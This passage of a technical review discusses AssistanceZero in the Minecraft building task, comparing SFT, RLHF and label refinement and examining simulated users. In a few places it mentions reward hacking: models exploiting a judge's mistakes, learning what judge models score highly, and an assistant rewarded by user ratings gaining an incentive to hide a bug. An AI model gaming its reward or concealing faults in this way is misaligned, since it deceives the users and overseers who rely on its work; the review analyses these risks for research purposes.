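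Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where the assistant trained only to empower the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals.

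## Whether supervised fine-tuning can stand in for RLHF

Laidlaw and colleagues' last argument against an RLHF baseline is that SFT alone often brings a language model close to RLHF performance, so an SFT baseline can replace an RLHF one. Their SFT assistant built only about 3% of the house. Leaving out an RLHF assistant matters little if it would have done only slightly better, but if it would have done much better, AssistanceZero's win over the SFT assistant is much weaker evidence that AssistanceZero would also beat RLHF.

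### The evidence from LIMA

The one paper cited for this claim, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), fine-tuned a pretrained language model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 prompt-response pairs. Of these, 750 came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, the researchers wrote 200, and 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. The training used no reinforcement learning or preference data.

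Crowd workers then compared the model's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. The table shows how often they preferred LIMA's response or saw no significant difference.

| Compared with | LIMA preferred or tied |
|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic, trained on AI feedback) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 43% |

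This was a striking result in 2023, but it doesn't measure what RLHF adds to SFT. The RLHF assistants started from different pretrained models than LIMA, so the comparison mixes the effects of the training method and the starting model. Of the competitors, only Alpaca shared LIMA's starting model, and it was also trained with SFT, on 52,000 examples. To measure the effect of RLHF, Zhou and colleagues would have had to train LIMA further with RLHF and compare the two versions. Counting ties in LIMA's favor also makes it look stronger, since by the same figures workers strictly preferred GPT-4's response 57% of the time.

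Preference comparisons can also miss mistakes. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 mathematics problems. On a mathematics test, the LIMA-style model gave many wrong answers, yet a language model judge preferred its responses more often. In MBAG, how well a block is presented doesn't affect whether it is correct.

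LIMA's results on conversation are more relevant to an assistance game. When its training data contained no dialogues, the model failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges in six of ten test conversations. Adding 30 dialogues raised the share of excellent responses from 45.2% to 76.1%. A few demonstrations of interaction can help a great deal, at least when the model has already learned a lot about conversation.

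Shani and colleagues' teaching experiment compares RLHF and SFT more directly. With the larger teacher, multi-turn RLHF beat SFT by a wide margin. That margin somewhat overstates the difference, because the RLHF teacher had trained on the preferences of the same judge that scored the comparison, but the two methods are still hard to call close on that task.

### What later comparisons found

Researchers have since compared SFT with reinforcement learning from the same starting model. Most of this work uses a program to check answers, so it tests reinforcement learning without the errors of human feedback. It is still relevant to MBAG, where a program can check every block.

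In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter model on two tasks, then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. Each task had a text version and an image version. After initial SFT, the researchers continued training with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computation for each.

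| Task under the new rules | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card figures are the share of games solved, and the navigation figures are the share of individual steps that were correct. More SFT made the model worse in every case, while reinforcement learning made it better.

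Without the initial SFT, reinforcement learning failed in the text version of the card game because the model gave rambling answers that the checking program could not reward. With too much SFT, the model overfitted to the old rules, and reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under new ones. An RLHF baseline can therefore fail because of the SFT model it starts from.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue that the training data caused much of SFT's failure. They used the card game and Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. If the instructions always call the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", the model can learn the task without using that part of the prompt. To check this, they told the model to use numbers for the moves but scored its answers by the old words. One SFT model succeeded 93% of the time, so it had learned to solve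 the puzzle but was ignoring the new instructions.

To remedy this, they gave the moves random names in each training example. They also tried demonstrations that included written reasoning. The table shows success rates for the Qwen model they trained on small Sokoban puzzles with one box.

| Training | Same kind of puzzle | Renamed moves | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on moves only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
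| SFT with varied names | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
| SFT with reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 28% |
| SFT with both | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 55–76% | 10% |

SFT with both changes did best, but the reinforcement learning baseline was weak. With a Llama model, the baseline solved only 43% of puzzles of the kind it had trained on, while SFT with both changes solved 99%. The study's appendix describes a Sokoban reward of 1 for matching an expert's move and only a small format score for any other well-formed move. This reward penalises different moves that work equally well and does not reward the model for improving on the expert.

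The reasoning demonstrations also came from a model that Lin and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning on each task. SFT copied that model's successful answers, so the experiment doesn't show that SFT could have reached the same result without reinforcement learning.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case using mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on 12 tests of other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8, while SFT on one correct solution per problem raised it less. But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts at each problem, so the researchers gave SFT as many. With about 138,000 attempts, most with wrong final answers, SFT matched reinforcement learning. It did better still when 90% of the attempts came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from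 a larger model.

Some of the original gap may reflect the format of the answers. After SFT on the larger model's solutions, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing would score around 10%. A score that low suggests the scoring program often failed to find an answer. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%, so this test accounts for about 3.7 points of the difference between their 12-test averages.

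These studies weaken the claim that SFT can only memorise. They also show that SFT can pass on what another model learned through reinforcement learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, notes that small models sometimes do better by copying a stronger model than by reinforcement learning. Researchers could similarly train an SFT assistant in MBAG on recordings of AssistanceZero, and that assistant might build well. But they would have to train AssistanceZero first, so they wouldn't learn how to do without it.

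### Better demonstrations or more preferences

None of those experiments used unreliable human feedback, the usual problem with RLHF. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studies what happens when both the demonstrations and the comparisons contain mistakes.

In one study, a small language model wrote flawed demonstrations for a larger one and then judged pairs of answers. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. After SFT on the demonstrations, the larger model was more accurate than the small one. Further training with DPO, a preference method that needs no separate reward model, helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the model worse.

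Ye and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the penalty is weak, the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, and if it is strong, the model can't change enough to unlearn the mistakes it picked up from the demonstrations. DPO did improve the model when the judge was always right.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to improve the demonstrations:

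1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it did not train on.
3. Ask a judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstration if the judge prefers the new answer, up to a limit of 15% of the data in each round.
5. Fine-tune a fresh model on the revised data, and repeat.

Suppose 60% of the demonstrations are correct and each new answer independently has a 60% chance of being correct. Only the demonstration is right in 24% of pairs, and only the new answer is right in another 24%. A judge who picks the right answer in 70% of these pairs will fix 16.8% of the data and spoil 7.2%. Without the limit on replacements, the correct share would rise from 60% to 69.6%. When the researchers replaced demonstrations without asking a judge, performance fell.

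Label refinement beat DPO in all four of the study's main simulated comparisons. The study also tested label refinement with people, who had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. Both methods received 1,000 comparisons per round for two rounds. Label refinement kept improving a 70-billion-parameter model, while DPO either improved it slowly or stopped improving it early, depending on the penalty. The study didn't test RLHF with a reward model and PPO, which might behave differently.

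This work supports using feedback to improve demonstrations, but not relying on SFT alone. Label refinement needs someone to make comparisons, just as RLHF does, and those comparisons produced the improvement over SFT. MBAG also differs from the setting where DPO failed, because a program with the blueprint can judge progress correctly every time.

Label refinement could still make a useful extra baseline in MBAG. Researchers could restart a recorded session partway through, let the SFT assistant play the next minute with the simulated user, and keep its actions if they led to more progress than the helper's. For a fair comparison, they would also have to replay the helper's actions with the simulated user. However, the SFT assistant was trained on only nine recordings, and nothing suggests that errors in them were its main problem. Replacing some of the helper's actions would do little about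 the shortage of recordings unless researchers also added new sessions.

### Whether the claim transfers to MBAG

Zhou and colleagues explain LIMA's success with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which is that a language model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

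The explanation depends on what was in the pretraining data. Web text contains so many examples of people answering questions and giving advice that LIMA could take most of its own training set directly from websites. SFT in LIMA mainly had to bring out skills that the model already had. The MBAG model's 10,000 simulated episodes contain no examples of an assistant, so SFT had to teach it how to help from nine sessions.

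Zhou and colleagues also found that variety and quality mattered more than quantity. Training a smaller model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve its responses, but filtering the examples for quality raised its average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Nine recordings of one kind of task offer far less variety than 1,000 prompts on topics from cooking to physics.

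The results of supervised fine-tuning also depend on the strength of the starting model. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of different strengths on the same worked solutions to mathematics problems. Stronger models learned methods, such as checking a step and going back, that also helped with science and programming. Weaker models gained little or got worse, and tended to copy the length of the solutions without the reasoning. An MBAG assistant could similarly copy how often the helper moves and places blocks without learning when to do so.

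According to the same study, SFT should not be stopped too early, because performance on other subjects often fell at first and then recovered with more training. With the same batch size and number of updates, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on a science test, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. This adds to the concern that the best SFT assistant in MBAG used the longest training in the search, although its 100 passes were already far more than Ren and colleagues used.

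LIMA gives little reason to expect SFT and RLHF to perform similarly in MBAG. But RLHF might not do much better than SFT, because it would start from the same weak model. If the SFT assistant almost never places a block in a useful spot, raters will have few good actions to prefer. The gap between the methods could be larger than in chat because demonstrations are scarce, or smaller because neither method starts from a capable model.

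### The trade-offs

| Method | Data needed | Who judges what | Can it exceed its demonstrators? | Does it reward resolving uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Recordings of good help | Nobody, once researchers have chosen the recordings | Somewhat, by avoiding their occasional errors | No, it only copies any such behaviour in the recordings |
| Label refinement | Recordings and comparisons | A judge compares old and new demonstrations | Yes, if the judge recognises improvements | Only if the judge sees the benefit |
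| RLHF on single actions | Comparisons and a simulated user | A rater compares isolated actions | Yes, if the rater recognises better actions | Only if the rater can foresee the benefit |
| RLHF on longer clips | Comparisons and a simulated user | A rater compares the results of short stretches of play | Yes | Yes, if the benefit arrives within the clip |
| AssistanceZero | Known goals and a simulated user | A program compares blocks with the blueprint | Yes, it has no assistant demonstrations to copy | Yes |

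The last column depends heavily on clip length. In the earlier example of a trial block, the assistant gives a 40% chance that a wall should be one block higher, and ten more blocks depend on the answer. A rater who sees only the trial block and follows the Bradley-Terry model will prefer it to waiting about 45% of the time:

$$0.4\,\sigma(1) + 0.6\,\sigma(-1) \approx 0.45.$$

Now suppose the clip is long enough for the user to respond and the assistant to finish the job. If the block was right, the assistant adds ten more and the clip gains 11 points. If it was wrong, the user breaks it, and the loss and the repair cancel. Assuming that the user otherwise does the same work in both clips, the rater prefers the trial block about 70% of the time:

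$$0.4\,\sigma(11) + 0.6\,\sigma(0) \approx 0.70.$$

The longer clip turns a small majority against the trial block into a clear majority for it.

### Comparing clips instead of actions

Laidlaw and colleagues cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) as an example of RLHF for a single agent, but people in that study compared clips one or two seconds long, not single actions. They could choose one clip, call the two equal, or say that they couldn't compare them. The reward model scored each step, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicted people's choices from the difference between the two clips' total scores. A reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent on these scores while people continued to compare new clips.

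Christiano and colleagues report that people could compare short clips almost as quickly as single states, and that the clips were significantly more helpful. The average comparison took three to five seconds, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The method worked even though the clips usually began in different situations, which makes comparisons harder to interpret.

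*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that single-step comparisons can be easy to collect, since a rater may need only one frame of a video game, and that they provide more detailed feedback for training. Its method accepts comparisons of either single steps or clips. Clips are the more natural choice for MBAG, where most single actions are movements.

### A proposed RLHF baseline for MBAG

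No published study appears to have trained an MBAG assistant with RLHF. The closest work trains groups of language models to collaborate. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) collects comparisons of the group's joint behaviour throughout training, so that the data match the models' current behaviour. However, it trains the agents together, whereas an MBAG assistant would have to learn to help a fixed simulated user.

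The following design is a proposal. It uses the simulated user that Laidlaw and colleagues had already built.

To make the clips, researchers would have the simulated user play with a mixture of idle, partly trained and SFT assistants, and save the game at many points. From each saved point, they would play the next 60 steps twice, with the same blueprint and user but different assistant behaviour. Ten thousand pairs would take 1.2 million steps, about a quarter of the steps PPO used in the original study.

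They should also use the same seed for the user's random number generator both times. Suppose the user has a 2 in 15 chance of placing a correct block at each step, as in the earlier example, and the better assistant adds two extra blocks per clip. If the user's random choices are independent between the two clips, the better assistant's clip will show more progress only about 70% of the time. Repeating those choices would remove much of this noise until the assistants' actions lead the user to do something different.

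The pairs also need the right kind of variety. Nika and colleagues point out that a comparison gives information about the reward only through the differences between its two clips. If both clips in every pair contain the same number of wrong blocks, the reward model can't learn how bad a wrong block is.

**Labels.** A program could use the blueprint to calculate each clip's total shared reward, $G_1$ and $G_2$, and then choose clip 1 with probability

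$$0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(G_1 - G_2).$$

Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however obvious the choice is. Under this assumption, the program would choose a clip that leads by two points 84% of the time, compared with 88% without the random answers.

People should label some pairs too. At the pace of the human recordings, a 60-step clip lasts about 48 seconds, so watching 1,000 pairs would take about 27 hours, or under seven hours at four times the speed. Raters would see the blueprint and judge which clip left the house in a better state. Comparing their choices with the program's would show whether people notice the help that the reward counts and whether they value anything it leaves out.

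The reward model would see the blueprint and both players' actions and score each step. Because the true reward is known, researchers could test the reward model on new houses before training an assistant with it. It should easily learn from the program's labels that right blocks earn a point and wrong ones lose a point, but learning this from human labels would be harder.

The assistant would start from the SFT model and train with PPO on the learned reward, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. That penalty needs careful tuning because the SFT assistant builds very little, and too strong a penalty would keep it that way. Researchers should collect new clips as the assistant improves and train a second assistant the same way on the true reward. Without the second assistant, they couldn't tell whether a poor result came from the preferences or from PPO, which struggled in MBAG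 even with the true reward.

Researchers could also leave out the reward model. *SP3O* (2026) uses preferences between clips to estimate the difference in their returns and updates the policy from that estimate. For example, if seven of ten raters prefer one clip, the Bradley-Terry model implies that its return is about 0.85 higher. Leaving out the reward model would remove one source of error, but researchers would no longer have a reward model to check separately.

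### What each result would show

The test would use the same houses, simulated user and measures as the original comparison with SFT.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Neither PPO assistant improves much on SFT | SFT was a fair stand-in for this form of RLHF, but the difficulty lies in PPO or the starting model, not in judging actions |
| Only the assistant with the true reward improves | The preferences or the reward model are the obstacle, which supports the worry about human judgement |
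| Both improve on SFT but fall well short of AssistanceZero | SFT was a poor stand-in, but AssistanceZero still has an advantage over RLHF |
| The RLHF assistant matches AssistanceZero | The published comparison gives no reason to prefer AssistanceZero to RLHF in MBAG |

A further test would vary the clip length from 1 to 60 steps while keeping the total rating time the same. If rating single actions produced much worse assistants, Laidlaw and colleagues would be right that single actions are hard to judge, but that would be a reason to use longer clips, not to leave out RLHF.

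If an RLHF assistant did well, that would not be evidence against assistance games as a model of help, because the assistant would be solving an assistance game with a different training method. It would have trained with a user who knows the goal, on an estimate of the reward they share. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the person can act only by stating preferences. In the proposed baseline, the simulated user would also build.

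## The simulated user behind every comparison

The proposed RLHF baseline would train with a simulated user, as PPO and AssistanceZero did. If that user behaves differently from a person, every method that depends on it performs worse, though not always in the same way. The published comparisons in MBAG used two simulated users, one trained by behaviour cloning and one called piKL, which combines cloning with search.

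| Assistant | Role of the simulated user in training | Simulated user in the test |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | The cloned user plays alongside it | The same cloned user |
| AssistanceZero, compared with PPO | The cloned user plays alongside it | The same cloned user |
| Pretrained | It imitates the cloned user | The piKL user |
| SFT | It starts from the pretrained assistant, and researchers choose its settings with the cloned user | The piKL user |
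| AssistanceZero, compared with SFT | The piKL user plays alongside it | The same piKL user |

The choice of user also changes how helpful an assistant looks. AssistanceZero built about a quarter of the house with either user, but it raised the completion rate much more with the cloned user, because that user leaves much of the house unfinished when it works alone.

### Eight models of a Minecraft player

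Laidlaw and colleagues built eight simulated users:

- two that learned to build houses alone by reinforcement learning, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero;
- three that learned by behaviour cloning, from nine recordings of people building alone, nine recordings of people with an expert helper, or all 18;
- three piKL models, each of which uses one of the cloned models to guide a tree search.

They measured how well each model predicts people by averaging its behaviour-cloning loss over recorded actions, where lower is better. They tested the cloned and piKL models on recordings those models had not been trained on. They also had each model build 1,000 houses alone and compared its speed with people's.

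| Simulated user | Prediction error, person alone | Prediction error, person with helper | House built in 5 min | In 10 min | In 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Cloned, solo recordings | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| Cloned, assisted recordings | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Cloned, all recordings | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
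| piKL, solo recordings | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted recordings | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all recordings | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, an error of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's action a probability of about 15%. The PPO model's error of 12.23 means a probability of about five in a million. Guessing uniformly among all 12,107 actions would give an error of 9.4, so the PPO model predicted people's actions worse than chance.

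A model can build well and still predict people badly because there are many good ways to build a house. Suppose ten blocks are equally useful and a person picks one at random. A model that gives each block a 10% chance has an error of 2.3. A model that always builds from left to right, and so gives the leftmost block a 99% chance, has an error of 6.1, even though every block it places is correct. People also hesitate and make mistakes, and training a model to maximise reward generally discourages both. The AlphaZero model was trained with a penalty of 0.2 for each step in which it did nothing.

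The cloned models have the opposite problem. They predict individual actions well but build slowly, probably because their errors compound. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed memory from the model trained on all the recordings, its error on solo recordings rose from 1.89 to 2.13, but it built about as much as before. Memory probably helps with prediction because the five people had different levels of skill. After a few hesitant steps, a model with memory can predict further hesitation more easily than one that sees only the current state.

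### How piKL combines cloning with search

A piKL user has access to the blueprint, so it can search for actions that earn reward. It uses the same kind of search as AssistanceZero, but guided by probabilities from a cloned model. The constant $c$ in the search formula controls how closely the user follows the clone.

Suppose the clone gives stepping aside a probability of 0.6 and placing a correct block 0.3. After nine simulations, the search has tried stepping aside six times, with an average rescaled value of 0.2, and placing the block three times, with a value of 0.8. With $c = 1$, the scores are

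$$0.2 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.46 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 + 0.3 \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 1.03,$$

so the search tries placing the block next. With $c = 30$, the value Laidlaw and colleagues chose, the scores are 7.9 and 7.6, so it tries stepping aside. A large $c$ keeps the search close to the clone's habits, while the differences in value still push it gradually towards useful actions. This lets the piKL user recover from situations where the clone alone might drift.

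The piKL user's realistic speed is partly a result of tuning. With $c = 10$, it built 60% of a house in five minutes, and with $c = 50$ it built 36%. Laidlaw and colleagues chose $c = 30$ partly because it matched people's speed, so the match at five minutes is not independent evidence that the model is realistic. The same setting also comes close to people's progress at 10 and 20 minutes, which is somewhat more reassuring.

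The search also assumes that the other player will do nothing. A piKL user therefore can't plan to leave a wall for the assistant or place a block to show the assistant its goal. It does these things only as far as the cloned model learned them from the recordings with a helper. This may be why the piKL model trained on all the recordings predicts people less well when they have help (2.20, versus 1.98 when they are alone). The gap is only half as large for the cloned model it uses.

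### Testing assistants with unfamiliar users

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight users, then tested every assistant with every user for 100 episodes per pair. In most pairs, the user took fewer actions than it did alone and the house was at least as complete. Assistants trained with piKL users did best overall, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero users did worst.

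One possible reason is that a nearly perfect user rarely misplaces a block, so the assistant can learn to treat every block as part of the plan and rarely sees anyone correct a mistake. The user also finishes the house so quickly that the assistant has little chance to practise helping.

The user model that best predicted individual actions did not produce the best assistants. For their main experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the piKL model trained on all the recordings. They wanted a simulated user that predicts people reasonably well, builds at a realistic speed, and produces an assistant that works with other users.

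The cross-test is less demanding than it may seem, because all six data-based users come from the same 18 recordings of five people. Four of the five had played Minecraft before, and the researchers told participants to build quickly and efficiently in the solo sessions. An assistant that works with all six users may still struggle with someone who builds slowly, experiments, or changes their mind. The cross-test also covered only AssistanceZero, so it doesn't show whether PPO or SFT would look better with a different user.

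### Changing only the simulated user

In MBAG, each user model led to a different assistant, but only one of those assistants was tested with real people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026) tests the simulator's effect directly with people. Its chat assistants all started from the same 3-billion-parameter model and differed only in the simulated user they trained with.

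The setup resembles an assistance game. A language model summarised what the user wanted in each of many conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT. The simulated user and two language models acting as judges saw this summary, but the assistant didn't. After a conversation of up to five turns, each judge scored it from 0 to 10, and the assistant trained on the average score.

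The simplest simulator was a 14-billion-parameter language model prompted to role-play a user. A second version took its opening message from a real conversation, and a third also received a random personality, such as an impatient one. The fourth was the same model fine-tuned on user messages from WildChat. For comparison, the researchers trained another assistant without a simulator. It wrote single replies to recorded conversations, and the judges scored each reply, much as in standard RLHF but without human raters.

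The table compares each assistant with the untrained one. Each assistant wrote one reply to each of the 1,024 real conversations in the WildBench benchmark. Three language models that were not used in training judged the replies against a list of requirements.

| Training | Win rate with people | Win rate on WildBench | WildBench requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 51.1% |
| Role-playing user | 50.6% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
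| Role-playing user, real first message | – | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-playing user, real first message and personality | – | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned user | 58.1% | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Single replies to recorded conversations | – | 67.9% | 61.0% |

The 283 participants wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At each of at least five turns, they chose between two assistants' replies shown side by side, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate of the assistant trained with the role-playing user was 46.5% to 54.9%, so the study found no clear benefit from that training. For the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, the interval was 54.3% to 61.8%. This assistant also beat the role-play-trained one in 57.3% of their direct comparisons.

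These are preferences between single replies, even though the assistants were trained on whole conversations. Both assistants answered from the same history, so the study didn't test how a conversation would go if one assistant wrote every reply. When a participant chose a reply that asked a useful question, both assistants benefited from the answer. The study may therefore understate the value of good planning. It also shows that people can compare single chat replies, although each choice took about two minutes, including writing an explanation.

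The role-playing user's instructions came from Wu and colleagues' COLLABLLM, and their trained assistant satisfied people more than its base model did. The new result doesn't contradict that finding, because Wu and colleagues started from a larger model, trained on the document task they tested, and used a reference document in the reward. A role-playing user can evidently be good enough for some tasks, but training with one isn't guaranteed to benefit people.

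On WildBench, the fine-tuned user's advantage over the simplest role-playing user was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points. There was no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on responding to the user. A benchmark of such problems could therefore make a poor simulator look adequate.

### Larger simulators

A more capable language model doesn't necessarily make a better simulated user. When newer models with 14 and 32 billion parameters role-played users with personalities, the assistants trained with them met 57.5% and 59.2% of WildBench requirements, compared with 57.7% for the original model. Assistants trained with fine-tuned users of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%.

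The researchers conclude that larger role-playing models gave no significant gain. This holds in comparisons against the original model, but the assistant trained with the newer 32-billion-parameter user narrowly beat the one trained with the newer 14-billion-parameter user (53.3%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points), so size may help role-playing users a little. The assistant trained with the smallest fine-tuned user still scored higher than the one trained with the largest role-playing user.

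The researchers suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person. In a separate comparison with real messages, role-playing users almost never ended the conversation, while the fine-tuned user usually stopped when the person had. Some measures of realism, such as similarity in meaning and message length, broadly matched the ranking of the trained assistants, but others, such as word length and capitalisation, didn't. As in MBAG, researchers can't safely choose a user model using only one measure of how well it imitates people.

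### What a familiar partner hides

The researchers also tested each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. The table gives judges' scores out of 100 for some of the pairs. The last simulator was trained on different WildChat conversations, mostly with newer versions of ChatGPT, and wasn't used to train any assistant.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with role-playing user with personality | Trained with fine-tuned user | Trained on single replies |
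|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
| Role-playing with personality | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 | 83.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 | 80.9 |
| Fine-tuned, held out | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 | 80.9 |

Testing only with the simplest role-playing user would have shown almost no difference between the assistant trained with that user (88.5) and the one trained with the fine-tuned user (88.7). With the held-out simulator, the gap between them is nearly ten points. The choice of simulated user can also affect whether a gap grows during a conversation. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user widened its lead over one trained with the second role-playing user at later turns when both were tested with the fine-tuned user, but the lead stayed about the same when they were tested with that role-playing user.

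Even a held-out simulator can overstate how much an assistant has improved. Training with the simplest role-playing user raised an assistant's score by 20 points with that user and by 12 points with the held-out one, yet people showed no clear preference for the trained assistant. This may be partly because people tested only writing tasks. But the same two language models judged both the training conversations and the tests with simulated users, so the assistant could also have learned what those models score highly, a problem that changing the simulated user does not remove.

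The held-out simulator isn't fully independent of the fine-tuned training partner, either. The researchers built both in the same way, using data from people on the same chat service. The simulator probably shares some of the partner's faults, which would favour the assistant that trained with that partner.

### Single replies against whole conversations

The assistant trained on single replies is the closest available test of Laidlaw and colleagues' concern about one-step RLHF, because the rest of the conversation didn't affect its reward. On WildBench, it won between 57.3% and 63.0% of comparisons against the three assistants trained with role-playing users, and 49.3% against the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, which is effectively a tie. The held-out simulator is a more neutral test, though not a perfect one, because WildBench favors single-reply training and a test with the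 fine-tuned user favors the assistant trained with that user. With the held-out simulator, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 1.9 points higher than the single-reply assistant, while the best assistant trained with a role-playing user scored 4.1 points lower.

In this experiment, a realistic user mattered more than interactive training. Single-reply training used conversation histories written by real people, and interactive training lost that advantage when a role-playing model wrote most of the user's messages. The study with people didn't include the single-reply assistant, so there is no direct evidence of which kind of training users would prefer.

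This result makes a one-step baseline more credible for chat than for MBAG, where a single action achieves far less. Single-reply training also drew on a very large collection of recorded conversations, whereas MBAG has 18 recorded episodes. Researchers could generate more MBAG histories with a simulated user, but the main advantage of one-step training is that it doesn't need one.

### Simulated users who rate the assistant

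A person may notice a mistake in a reply and rephrase the request without complaining. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* describes simulated users that model this unspoken judgement. Before writing each message, the simulator produces a hidden assessment of the assistant's last reply. The assessment contains a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and a brief summary of any criticism or praise. It also records whether the assistant followed the instructions and whether the user's reaction is critical, positive or neutral.

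WildChat doesn't contain these assessments, so the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro infer them from the conversation, including the user's next message. They then trained simulators on about 130,000 conversations with the assessments added. The simulators therefore learn from Gemini's guesses about what users were thinking.

The researchers checked the simulators' ratings against 909 conversations in which people had scored an assistant's help with mathematics or writing. The table shows the rank correlation between the simulators' average ratings and people's scores, where 1 means perfect agreement on the order.

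| Simulator size | Prompted to role-play | Trained with hidden assessments |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.244 | 0.384 |
| 12 billion | 0.295 | 0.401 |
| 27 billion | 0.343 | 0.383 |

The improvement is statistically significant for the two smaller models but not for the largest. A correlation of about 0.4 is useful but leaves a lot of disagreement. The trained simulators did not improve steadily with size, and when a real user had criticised the assistant, they were slightly less likely to criticise it than simulators fine-tuned without the assessments.

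The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with different simulators and sources of reward.

| Simulated user | Source of reward | WildBench requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted | Simulator's rating | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Trained with hidden assessments | Separate judge | 41.1% |
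| Trained with hidden assessments | Simulator's rating | 41.4% |

Using the simulator's own rating cut training computation by more than half because it removed the need for a separate judge. The differences in performance are much less convincing, since all five trained assistants are within 1.7 points of each other. The researchers report variation across three rounds of generating answers with each assistant, which doesn't show how much the results would change if they repeated the training. They report no test with people.

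With a separate judge, replacing the prompted user with the fine-tuned one improved the score by only 0.8 points. In a similar comparison with an assistant of the same size, the May study found a gain of 5.1 points over a role-playing user that began with a real message. The fine-tuned user was better in both studies, but the size of the benefit differed. The studies also differ in several other ways, including simulator size, conversation length and the judges used.

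Rewarding the assistant based on the user's rating also brings back the incentive to deceive that Laidlaw and colleagues wanted assistance games to avoid. The simulator assesses only faults that a user could realistically notice, so an assistant that hides a bug well enough would earn a high rating. Training on the simulator's rating takes fewer resources, but in this respect it is closer to RLHF than to an assistance game.

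### What a fair comparison needs

In MBAG, every method should use the same simulated user for training and for choosing settings. The piKL user trained on all the recordings is the obvious choice among the existing eight. Researchers would retrain PPO and choose the SFT settings with it, and use it for the proposed RLHF baseline. The pretrained assistant could also imitate this user instead of the slower cloned one. Each method would then have the same chance to adapt to the user's strengths and faults.

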